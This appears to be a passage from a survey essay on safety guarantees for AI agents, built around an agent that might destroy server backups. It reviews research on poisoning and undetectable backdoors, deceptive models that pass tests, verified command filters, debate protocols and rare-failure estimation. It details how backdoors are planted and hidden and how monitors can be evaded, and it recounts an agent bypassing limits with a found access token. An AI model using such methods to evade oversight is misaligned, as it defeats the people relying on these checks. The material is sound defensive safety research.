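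Both certificates also hold the rest of the training run fixed. Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix a random seed for each part, while Sosnin and colleagues use one set of initial weights and one order of examples. The attacker may know all of this but cannot choose it, so neither certificate covers a run with a different seed.

### 250 documents

Language models train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success hardly depends on the percentage of the training text the attacker controls. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text.

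Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and ran every combination with three random seeds. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

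The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 after the trigger means noticeably worse text, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training.

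The pattern also held for more targeted backdoors. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and success depended on the absolute number there too.

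The failure of the attack with 100 documents does not certify that every attack of that size would fail, because another attacker might write more effective documents. To certify a vote against 250 planted documents, the company would need at least 501 models, all in agreement. If they split the 260 billion tokens that the largest models trained on, each would get about 520 million, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. A model of that size can't administer a server, so voting is more practical for a monitor that answers "safe" or "dangerous" than for the agent itself.

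Voting does have an advantage in this comparison. With twice as much clean data, the company can train twice as many voters of the same quality, and so tolerate about twice as many planted documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, ordinary training got no such benefit from more data.

### A trainer who cheats

A company that hires someone else to train its model gives that person control of much more than a few hundred documents. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can find efficiently. They prove this separately for inspectors who can only query the model and for those who can read everything in it.

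The result about queries applies to any model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. A signature is a string that the holder of a secret key can attach to a message. Anyone can check it with a public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The trainer gives the finished model a check that treats one part of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it answers as before. An inspector who found an input on which the original and altered models differ would have forged a signature. But the trainer has the secret key and can sign any number of log files that make the server agent wipe the backups.

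Someone who reads the model's weights might notice the signature check. The other result rules out this kind of detection for a method called random Fourier features. An honest trainer draws a set of waves with random directions, measures the height of each wave at the input, and learns only how heavily to weight each one. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but draws the directions from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret vector. Adding this vector to an input moves it about half a wavelength along every wave, which flips the sign of each height and therefore the classifier's answer.

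Even an inspector with the weights and all the training data can't efficiently distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one, assuming a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Cryptographers have good reason to believe it is hard, since a fast solution would also give a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems they have studied for decades. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for simple ReLU networks with random weights, under a different assumption.

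They conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect. This is true of a general detector, but the company can still defend against the second construction, which lies entirely in the random draws. The company could wait until the trainer has fixed the code and data, choose the seed itself, and rerun the training to check the result. For a large language model, this check would take as much compute as the original training.

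Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who controls only the data can't obtain this kind of protection. The paper considers attackers who choose a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and who can get the rule into the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The proof is that if training on those examples installs the rule, then training is a way to learn the rule, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a working copy. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. ARC's result about obfuscated circuits doesn't apply here, because a poisoner can't write the function directly.

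Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using inputs of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models classified new inputs correctly 86–94% of the time, and the defender's reconstructions did so 85–93% of the time. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the input was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Attacker and defender then both scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

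The result assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers. Kaneko shows that an existing search method can find them when the trigger is a combination of a few strings, but it mostly fails for combinations of ten. For a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted, the defender would have to find 250 documents among 260 billion tokens. Kaneko also excludes attackers who design the training inputs, not just the labels, to carry information about the secret rule.

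### When chance picks the run

If nobody tampers with the data or the training process, there is no adversary during training. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, by Buck Shlegeris, distinguishes this situation from one where a misaligned model is already running. That model searches for gaps in safety measures, but SGD doesn't, so what matters in training is how common dangerous models are among those SGD might produce. Shlegeris writes that if half of the models it might produce were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of surviving.

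He lists several reasons for assuming the worst, and each calls for a different reply to someone who says that a scenario is far-fetched:

- If an opponent is searching for failures, the reply is that strange actions are exactly what the search will turn up. The critic has to argue that nothing is searching, or that harmful actions don't exist or are too hard to find.
- Some researchers think that most of the models SGD could find are deceptive. They should deny that the scenario is far-fetched and argue about how common such models are.
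- A researcher who wants a general solution, as cryptographers do, can agree that the assumption is pessimistic. It is still worth trying to solve the problem under that assumption until someone shows that this is impossible.
- Others choose bad scenarios because their work matters most there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as research advances. A little progress then changes the chance about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely can therefore admit that a scenario is worse than they expect, and still choose to work on it.
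- There may also be many separate ways to fail. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the team that labels the training data and poison it, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios as plausible as that one. If each had a 0.5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 39%. The reply is that this scenario probably won't happen, but somebody should rule it out anyway.

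He adds Ryan Greenblatt's more general point that people's plans tend to be too optimistic.

The argument about how common deceptive models are applies to the choice of seed. A low probability of a dangerous model is therefore enough, and the company doesn't need a guarantee that covers every seed. But that probability has to be calculated over the models the company deploys, not over all training runs. Suppose one run in 100 produces a deceptive model that passes every test, while honest models pass only 10% of the time because of ordinary faults. A company that retrains until a model passes will deploy a deceptive one about 9% of the time, because retraining this way selects for deceptive models even though SGD doesn't.

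### A bound on selecting a dangerous predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound this probability for one type of system, a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It learns from data that records most text as "this person claimed X" rather than "X", so that it treats people's goals and lies as facts to explain instead of imitating them. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a given starting point and the same data.

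A guardrail uses the predictor to check the predictor's own answers. It withholds any answer whose release would raise the estimated log-odds of a specified harm by more than a threshold. A predictor counts as dangerous if, despite the guardrail, deploying it would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a second threshold, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this definition come from the Bayesian posterior, not from the predictor.

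Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step t of training,

Pr[the predictor at step t is dangerous] ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues define C and R by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the overall probability of a dangerous predictor, because it is a weighted average of these shares. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, at most one run in a million has a dangerous predictor at any given step.

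The theorem requires only that C is finite and that training never reaches predictors that random weights couldn't produce. But it is informative only if C × R is well below 1, so the safety argument depends on the reasons for believing that C and R are both small.

R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000. They assume independence only in this illustration, not in the theorem, but the number depends almost entirely on it. If a single fault in how a network represents harm causes all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors have that fault, R is about one in a hundred.

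Measuring R would be hard even for a simple harm, because R concerns random weights at every level of loss, including the low losses that only trained networks normally reach. A network that guesses at random answers all of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so nobody will find a good predictor by drawing random weights. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics to estimate how rare such weights are.

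C is no easier to measure, since it compares the share of dangerous predictors before training with the share afterwards, which is what the theorem is supposed to bound. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one training run in a million produces a dangerous predictor would take about three million runs that produce none, and a reliable way to recognise a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R nor C is directly computable. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but they couldn't establish it by finding none.

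The main reason to expect a small C is a training condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. It forbids selecting a predictor based on what happens after it gives its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing among saved versions by how well they did in deployment. A company can check much of this by reading its training code.

The formal version of the condition is harder to check. It covers every rearrangement of possible futures that keeps the past and the starting probabilities the same, and requires training to treat a predictor and its rearranged version alike. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the forecast of its next move influences which way it goes. Left and right are mirror images, so a predictor that satisfies the condition can't steer the point towards +5 from both sides. It can still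 steer the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues concede that the condition is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

Even perfect compliance wouldn't make C small, because training can favour dangerous predictors without rewarding harm. For example, ARC worries that deception may be simpler than a collection of good habits. The condition makes the theorem a more precise form of Shlegeris's argument, where R is the frequency of bad models, which is unknown in both, and C is a correction in case training isn't neutral.

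A developer would also have to check the argument's other premises. Bengio and colleagues assume that an ideal predictor's approved answers don't add up to too much harm, though they could. They also assume that nobody has engineered the data or the starting probabilities, which excludes attackers who plant examples. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, adversarial queries, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

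They offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, so its guardrail becomes as safe as the ideal one. This argument doesn't depend on C or R, but they assume convergence only over the queries that normally arise in deployment. A predictor could satisfy that assumption and still be badly wrong about one rare query, such as a command containing a trigger.

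The company might want to use such a predictor as the monitor for its server agent, with the loss of the backups as the specified harm. The reason to expect a small R is weak here, because Bengio and colleagues consider harms that take many errors or very large ones. A single wrong estimate about a deletion command could be enough to lose the backups, as a single call was at PocketOS. That estimate might have to be far off, but one large error among millions of queries hardly changes the average loss, and there is little reason to think that predictors with one such error are rare. The company could require approvals on ten different days before a deletion takes effect, but a predictor that misjudges the command on one day may well misjudge it on all of them.

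## Guarantees that hold whatever the model outputs

A guarantee that holds whatever the model outputs doesn't require trust in any model's training. The server agent's model may emit any string, and the proof concerns only a separate check that decides what happens to the string. By contrast, a company that uses one trained model to monitor another still has to trust the monitor's training.

### Checking every command

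The simplest check is an ordinary program that stands between the model and the outside world. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) define a data type that lists the actions the program accepts, such as reading a file or calling a tool, and represent the model by a procedure with no body. The proof, checked by the programming language Dafny, therefore has to hold for any value of that type the procedure might return. Moon and Varshney prove that every effect the program produces complies with a written policy, whatever sequence of actions the model chooses.

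The proof shows that a simplified version of the program obeys the policy for every sequence of actions, and that each step of the detailed version matches a step of the simplified one with the same action. So no sequence of actions can make the detailed version violate the policy.

The theorem does not cover the language runtime, the operating system or the hardware. It also assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the listed actions. That assumption would have failed at PocketOS, where the agent found an access token and sent its request straight to Railway. If one of the listed actions is "run any shell command", the guarantee is only as strong as the restrictions on the shell.

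Many questions about a model's output take far more computation to answer than such a program can do, but the program can sometimes use the untrusted model to help answer them.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful, untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. The proof is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with small probability.

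Suppose the company has two maps of a computer network, with numbers in place of the machines' names. The agent claims that the maps show different networks, meaning that no renumbering turns one into the other. (Mathematicians call such maps non-isomorphic graphs.) If the maps showed the same network, the agent could prove it by giving the renumbering. To prove that there is none, it would have to rule out about 3 × 10⁶⁴ renumberings for a network of only 50 machines. An interactive proof is much shorter:

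1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the maps.
2. It renumbers the machines on that map at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which map the result came from.
4. The verifier accepts this round if the answer is right.

Suppose one map shows four machines in a chain, 1–2–3–4, and the other shows them in a star, with machine 1 connected to each of the others. A renumbered chain is still a chain, so the prover can always tell which map the verifier picked, which makes the protocol complete.

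Now suppose the agent's claim is false because both maps show a chain of four machines, numbered 1–2–3–4 on one and 2–4–1–3 on the other. Such a chain can be numbered in 12 ways, and randomly renumbering either map produces each of them with probability 1/12. The result therefore contains no information about the coin, so the prover is right exactly half the time. If the verifier requires 20 right answers in a row, a false claim succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, just under one in a million.

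This argument holds whatever the prover is and however long it computes, but it requires the coin to be secret. An agent that could read the verifier's memory would pass every round, so the company has to hide the verifier's random choices from the agent.

### Provers with limited computing power

This protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, also describes argument systems, which are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time.

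In one common design, the prover writes out a long proof and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of it. The verifier then picks a few places in the proof at random, and the prover reveals the text there. A prover with unlimited time could search for a different text with the same fingerprint and use it to change its proof after learning which places the verifier picked. Soundness therefore depends on the assumption that this search is infeasible.

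In return, arguments can be much faster. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols of both kinds for the same task. The number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation if soundness must hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but stays constant if it must hold only against polynomial-time provers.

The weaker kind of soundness seems good enough for AI, since every model runs on a real computer. But the hardness assumption must then hold against any method a very capable model might discover, including methods unknown to the people who tested the assumption.

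### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that it is correct. They tested this by training a transformer to compute greatest common divisors, which have short proofs. For 30 and 42, a model could answer 6 and give the integers 3 and −2 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model wrongly answered 3, no pair of integers would pass, because adding multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6.

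Soundness holds for every input and every model, so even a model built to deceive has only a small probability of getting a wrong answer accepted. Completeness, however, holds only on average, meaning that the trained model will probably answer correctly and prove its answer is correct when the input is drawn at random from a given distribution.

With existing methods, developers can prove soundness by analysing the verifier, which is a short program, and estimate completeness by testing the model on random inputs. If the model fails on a strange input, the company gets no answer, which is better than a wrong one.

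According to lecture slides from MIT, such a model can learn from transcripts of successful proofs or by reinforcement learning on the verifier's verdicts. Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to exploit mistakes in its reward, but a sound verifier rarely rewards a wrong answer.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models depend on hand-crafted verifiers, and it studies trained verifiers, which allow more tasks. But soundness then becomes a claim about how a neural network behaves on inputs chosen to fool it, so proving it involves all the difficulties of proving a guarantee over inputs.

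### Questions that need human judgement

Nobody can write a verifier for the claim that a sensible administrator would approve a migration plan. To study such claims, theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions.

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, although the honest prover may need exponential time. His theorem fails in general for computations that consult an oracle. The intuition, according to Chen and colleagues, is that if a conclusion depends on many answers from an unpredictable oracle, and one wrong answer can change it, the verifier has to check all the answers itself.

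Chen and colleagues make some of these computations verifiable by assuming that the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the conclusion can change only if more than 10% of the answers do. A model that reports a false conclusion must then have misreported more than 10% of the answers, and 50 random checks will catch at least one of these with probability above 99%. They also make the model send checksums of its answers at the start, so it can't adapt the answers to the checks.

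Chen and colleagues consider robustness natural, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on one person's answer isn't worth much. But safety claims often do depend on a single answer. If one of a plan's 1,000 commands would destroy the backups, checking 50 commands at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

One suggestion is to add redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against an occasional human error but doesn't make the safety claim much more robust. With five people judging each command, changing three answers out of 5,000 can still reverse the conclusion, so the verifier would need well over a thousand checks.

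### Two debaters without limits

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second prover. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's falsehoods.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 16. The right answer is 6, but Alice claims 7. The judge asks her to split the total, and she says that there are 4 below 8 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob replies that the second number is wrong. Alice splits it into 1 from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15, and Bob again challenges the second number. Two splits later, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that it isn't. The judge has checked only a few additions and one number. A debate about how many primes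 have up to 100 digits takes about 332 splits.

The general theorem is that debate with optimal play and a polynomial-time judge answers every question in Shamir's class. Unlike Shamir's theorem, it still holds when the judge consults an oracle. It sets no limit on either debater's computing power, and Bob relies on this because he must know the true count in every range. The judge must also apply the rules without error.

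Irving and colleagues base their practical case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where this holds. In their own small experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, by revealing pixels to a classifier that saw only six of them. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs couldn't fake pixels, however, and a human judge may be much easier to mislead. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may not be able to change the judge's mind.

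### An honest debater with limited time

The theorem is of little use if the honest debater needs exponential time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) therefore require the honest debater to run in polynomial time, but allow the dishonest one unlimited computation.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For example, the server agent might write a 10,000-step migration plan, and the administrator would read only one step. If every step is right, even an all-powerful Bob can't point to an error. If one is wrong, an honest Bob can find it by checking each step in turn, which takes about as long as carrying out the reasoning. The debaters and the judge may also question separate copies of each model that haven't seen the rest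 of the debate, which makes it harder to keep up a lie.

This version assumes that the human judge would always give the same, correct answer to the same question. Another version allows answers to vary at random, as they do when different people judge. It requires that if the chance of a "yes" to each question changes by at most x, the chance of the final answer being "yes" must change by less than K times x, for some fixed K.

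The number of human judgements then depends on K but not on the length of the task, though it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, the judge would collect about 20 million human answers about the disputed step, and the honest debater would win only 60% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised a version with different constants in the proof assistant Lean. They leave open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some questions.

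### Obfuscated arguments

Alice may be unable to write out every step in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that this form can be far too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short. A recursive debate avoids writing out every step. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob challenges one, Alice splits that one, and so on until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge. The debate about primes works this way, but it requires Bob to know which subclaim is false.

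Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. If he guesses, Alice divides that interval in the same way, and he has to guess again. He will almost certainly end up challenging a true subclaim and lose.

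This is an obfuscated argument. The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a valid argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after it had come up in debates between people.

### Estimating which subclaims are false

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. He only has to estimate probabilities:

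1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They then split this subclaim in the same way.
4. When the subclaims are simple enough, a person judges the last one.

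Alice scores if Bob's estimates in one round are inconsistent, in the direction she predicted, with his estimate in the round before or with the human judgement at the end. She also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob considers her answer more probable.

In the debate about RSA-2048, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He can then give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still consistently hold that the number isn't prime. Alice can't locate the factor either, so she will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split, it is off by about one percentage point. She earns almost nothing, and she has already lost most of the initial reward by giving an answer that Bob considered improbable.

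Bob could also abuse this freedom by casting a little doubt on every part of a correct argument. The theorem therefore guarantees a reward for honesty only if the argument is stable. In a stable argument, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where the constant ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to make her claim false, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. If a claim needs all q of its subclaims to be true, such as the claim that no step of a plan destroys a backup, ρ is q.

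The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks to 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate with d levels, so developers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal. When a claim depends on all of its subclaims, this is no better than letting Bob challenge subclaims at random. Alice may do better by offering overlapping evidence, such as many tests of the same code, so that her conclusion doesn't depend on any single piece of it.

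Only completeness depends on stability. Without stability, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't win on average. Completeness allows Bob unlimited computing power but requires that an honest Alice be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument. Soundness assumes that both have limited computing power, and Bob needs only moderately more than Alice as long as q is small. The human judge decides only the last subclaim, but must decide it correctly.

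An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused a mistake in its main theorem. Three researchers, who also coauthored the July 2026 version, found the mistake and corrected the definition.

Soundness is weaker here than in the protocol for network maps. For every Alice, some Bob does well against her, so Bob's strategy may depend on hers. The proof constructs this Bob by a procedure that needs the true answer to every subclaim, which would take exponential time. It therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers have to hope that training finds him.

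The bound also concerns Alice's average score over randomly drawn questions. Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate has four levels, so that an honest Alice scores about 0.001. If she lies about one question in a million, her expected score falls by only about a billionth. For the theorem to detect this difference, its error term would have to be even smaller, and the bound on Bob's size would then contain a factor of more than 10¹⁸. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their result is average-case. It may be good enough where single mistakes do little harm, but here the company could lose its backups because of one answer.

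### Harm that the policy permits

Suppose the company's program provably refuses every command that deletes or changes a backup. The agent has permission to edit the live database, so it corrupts the records a little at a time. Each night an ordinary script makes a new backup and discards the oldest. After 30 nights, every backup contains the corrupted records, and the agent has never issued a forbidden command.

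A verified system can still cause harm, without any theorem failing, if the written policy doesn't match what the company wanted. Moon and Varshney list this among the ways verified systems can cause harm, and it occurred in their own experiments. They had language models write the formal specifications, and in some cases the safety condition referred to a list that the model had left empty. The condition then held trivially, because there were no entries that could violate it. The proof succeeded, and the specification also passed three automatic tests of its quality.

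The company could add a rule against large edits to the database, and another when somebody finds a way around the first. Debate has an advantage over such rules because it doesn't need a written policy. Bob can point out that corrupted records will reach the backups, and the administrator can recognise the harm without having anticipated it. But this works only if Bob knows what the edits will do and the administrator understands his explanation. The specification is then whatever the administrator would conclude, including any mistakes.

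### Answers that nobody can check

Suppose the agent recommends a new backup supplier, claiming it will be the most reliable one over the next ten years. This claim has no short proof, and a debate about it may never reach a statement that a person can check today. The verifier remains sound if it rejects every such recommendation, but then it is useless for this task, and if it accepts the ones that seem convincing, it is no longer sound.

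Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. This could keep debaters honest, but it wouldn't produce an answer.

A verifier may also fail because it lacks the relevant knowledge, even if the question has a definite answer. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used language models as both prover and verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, the verifier lacked the knowledge to judge the arguments, and its verdicts were close to chance. The classical theory of interactive proofs doesn't cover this failure because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, it assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

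In both cases, the company has to give up either the task or the guarantee. But distrusting the model lets it install a new one every month, even one with a backdoor nobody can detect, without redoing the proof about its command program.

However, the agent can take only actions that the check can handle. Moon and Varshney verified a framework with four kinds of action, and they note that wider interfaces need more cases in the proof. An administrator's work often requires unlisted actions, and the company must write a rule for when each action it adds is safe. The rule for restarting a service may be one line long. To write a rule for editing the database, the company would have to specify which edits are legitimate, and it may have bought the agent because nobody had time to do that.

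## Guarantees over deployment contexts

A guarantee over deployment contexts has to cover changes to the systems an AI agent acts on. A company writes rules for its server agent's actions based on the systems it has at the time. A rule that lets the agent delete storage volumes becomes dangerous if an engineer later moves the backups onto one of them, even though nobody has changed the model or the program that checks its commands.

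The simplest context is one that never changes. Suppose requests always come from the same distribution, and the agent fails on one request in a million. At 100 million requests a day, that makes about 100 failures a day. At a million requests a day it makes one on average, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%. (In a footnote, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put this chance at about 1, using an approximation that works only when the expected number of failures is well below one.)

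Developers want to know the failure rate before release, but counting failures in tests is slow. If they see no failures in n independent tests, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that ran a version of OpenAI's o4-mini 2,800 times without seeing a certain kind of cheating. That result is compatible with a rate of one in a thousand.

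### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Early work on this problem used very small language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often transformers with one, two and four layers would output a particular token on random inputs. They found the true probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, so few that plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

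They compared four methods, two of which used importance sampling. This draws inputs from a different distribution q that produces the rare output more often, then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution,

Pr[failure] = average, over x drawn from q, of (p(x)/q(x)) × (1 if x causes a failure, otherwise 0)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs drawn from q cause the output, and each of those 100 is 10,000 times less likely under p than under q. The estimated probability of the output under p is then 0.1 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000, from only 1,000 runs.

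Quadratic logit decomposition, another of the four methods, splits the network's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones without searching for a failing input. However, the method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

Importance sampling did best in these tests. However, it has to find inputs that cause the output, which can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit scrambled summary. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate as 2⁻²⁵⁶. ARC's matching sampling principle is about estimates like this one, which rely on the model's structure instead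 of examples.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

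Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones, much as nine successive one-in-ten chances multiply to one in a billion. Its estimates were less biased but varied more. It generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, while quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized much more. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its backups should probably prefer the method that overestimates.

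In these experiments the input varies and the model always picks its most likely next token. A deployed model usually samples its tokens at random, so it can handle the same prompt correctly a thousand times and then fail. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

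Several groups now estimate such rates by altering the model so that it fails more often. Angell and colleagues push its internal activity towards harmful answers and then apply importance sampling. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights instead. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities below one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to adjust the weights.

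Reichherzer and colleagues start from the change that safety training made. In their main example, they trained the model Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens in a way that always takes the same time, because the running time of an ordinary comparison can leak information. If p_M(u) and p_N(u) are the probabilities of the next token u before and after this training, they sample from

p_α(u) ∝ p_M(u) × (p_M(u)/p_N(u))^α

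With α = −1 this is the trained model, with α = 0 it is the original, and larger values push the model further in the unsafe direction. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs used the unsafe comparison. Over part of the range, the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly a straight line in α. Reichherzer and colleagues calculate its slope from the probabilities of the failing outputs and extend the line back to α = −1 to estimate the trained model's failure rate. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, at rates down to about one in 100,000. They acknowledge that the line is not guaranteed to stay straight.

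These methods require a definition of the failure beforehand, and they underestimate its probability if the altered model fails in only some of the ways the real one does. Suppose the server agent could destroy the backups with an ordinary deletion command or an obscure configuration change, but the altered model only uses the deletion command. The estimate leaves out the configuration change, and drawing more samples from the same altered model probably won't reveal it.

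### From test prompts to a release

Accurately measuring how often a model answers one prompt harmfully may tell us little about how often it will do so on another. Angell and colleagues found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. In a large deployment, much of the risk may come from a few unusually bad prompts that no tester tried.

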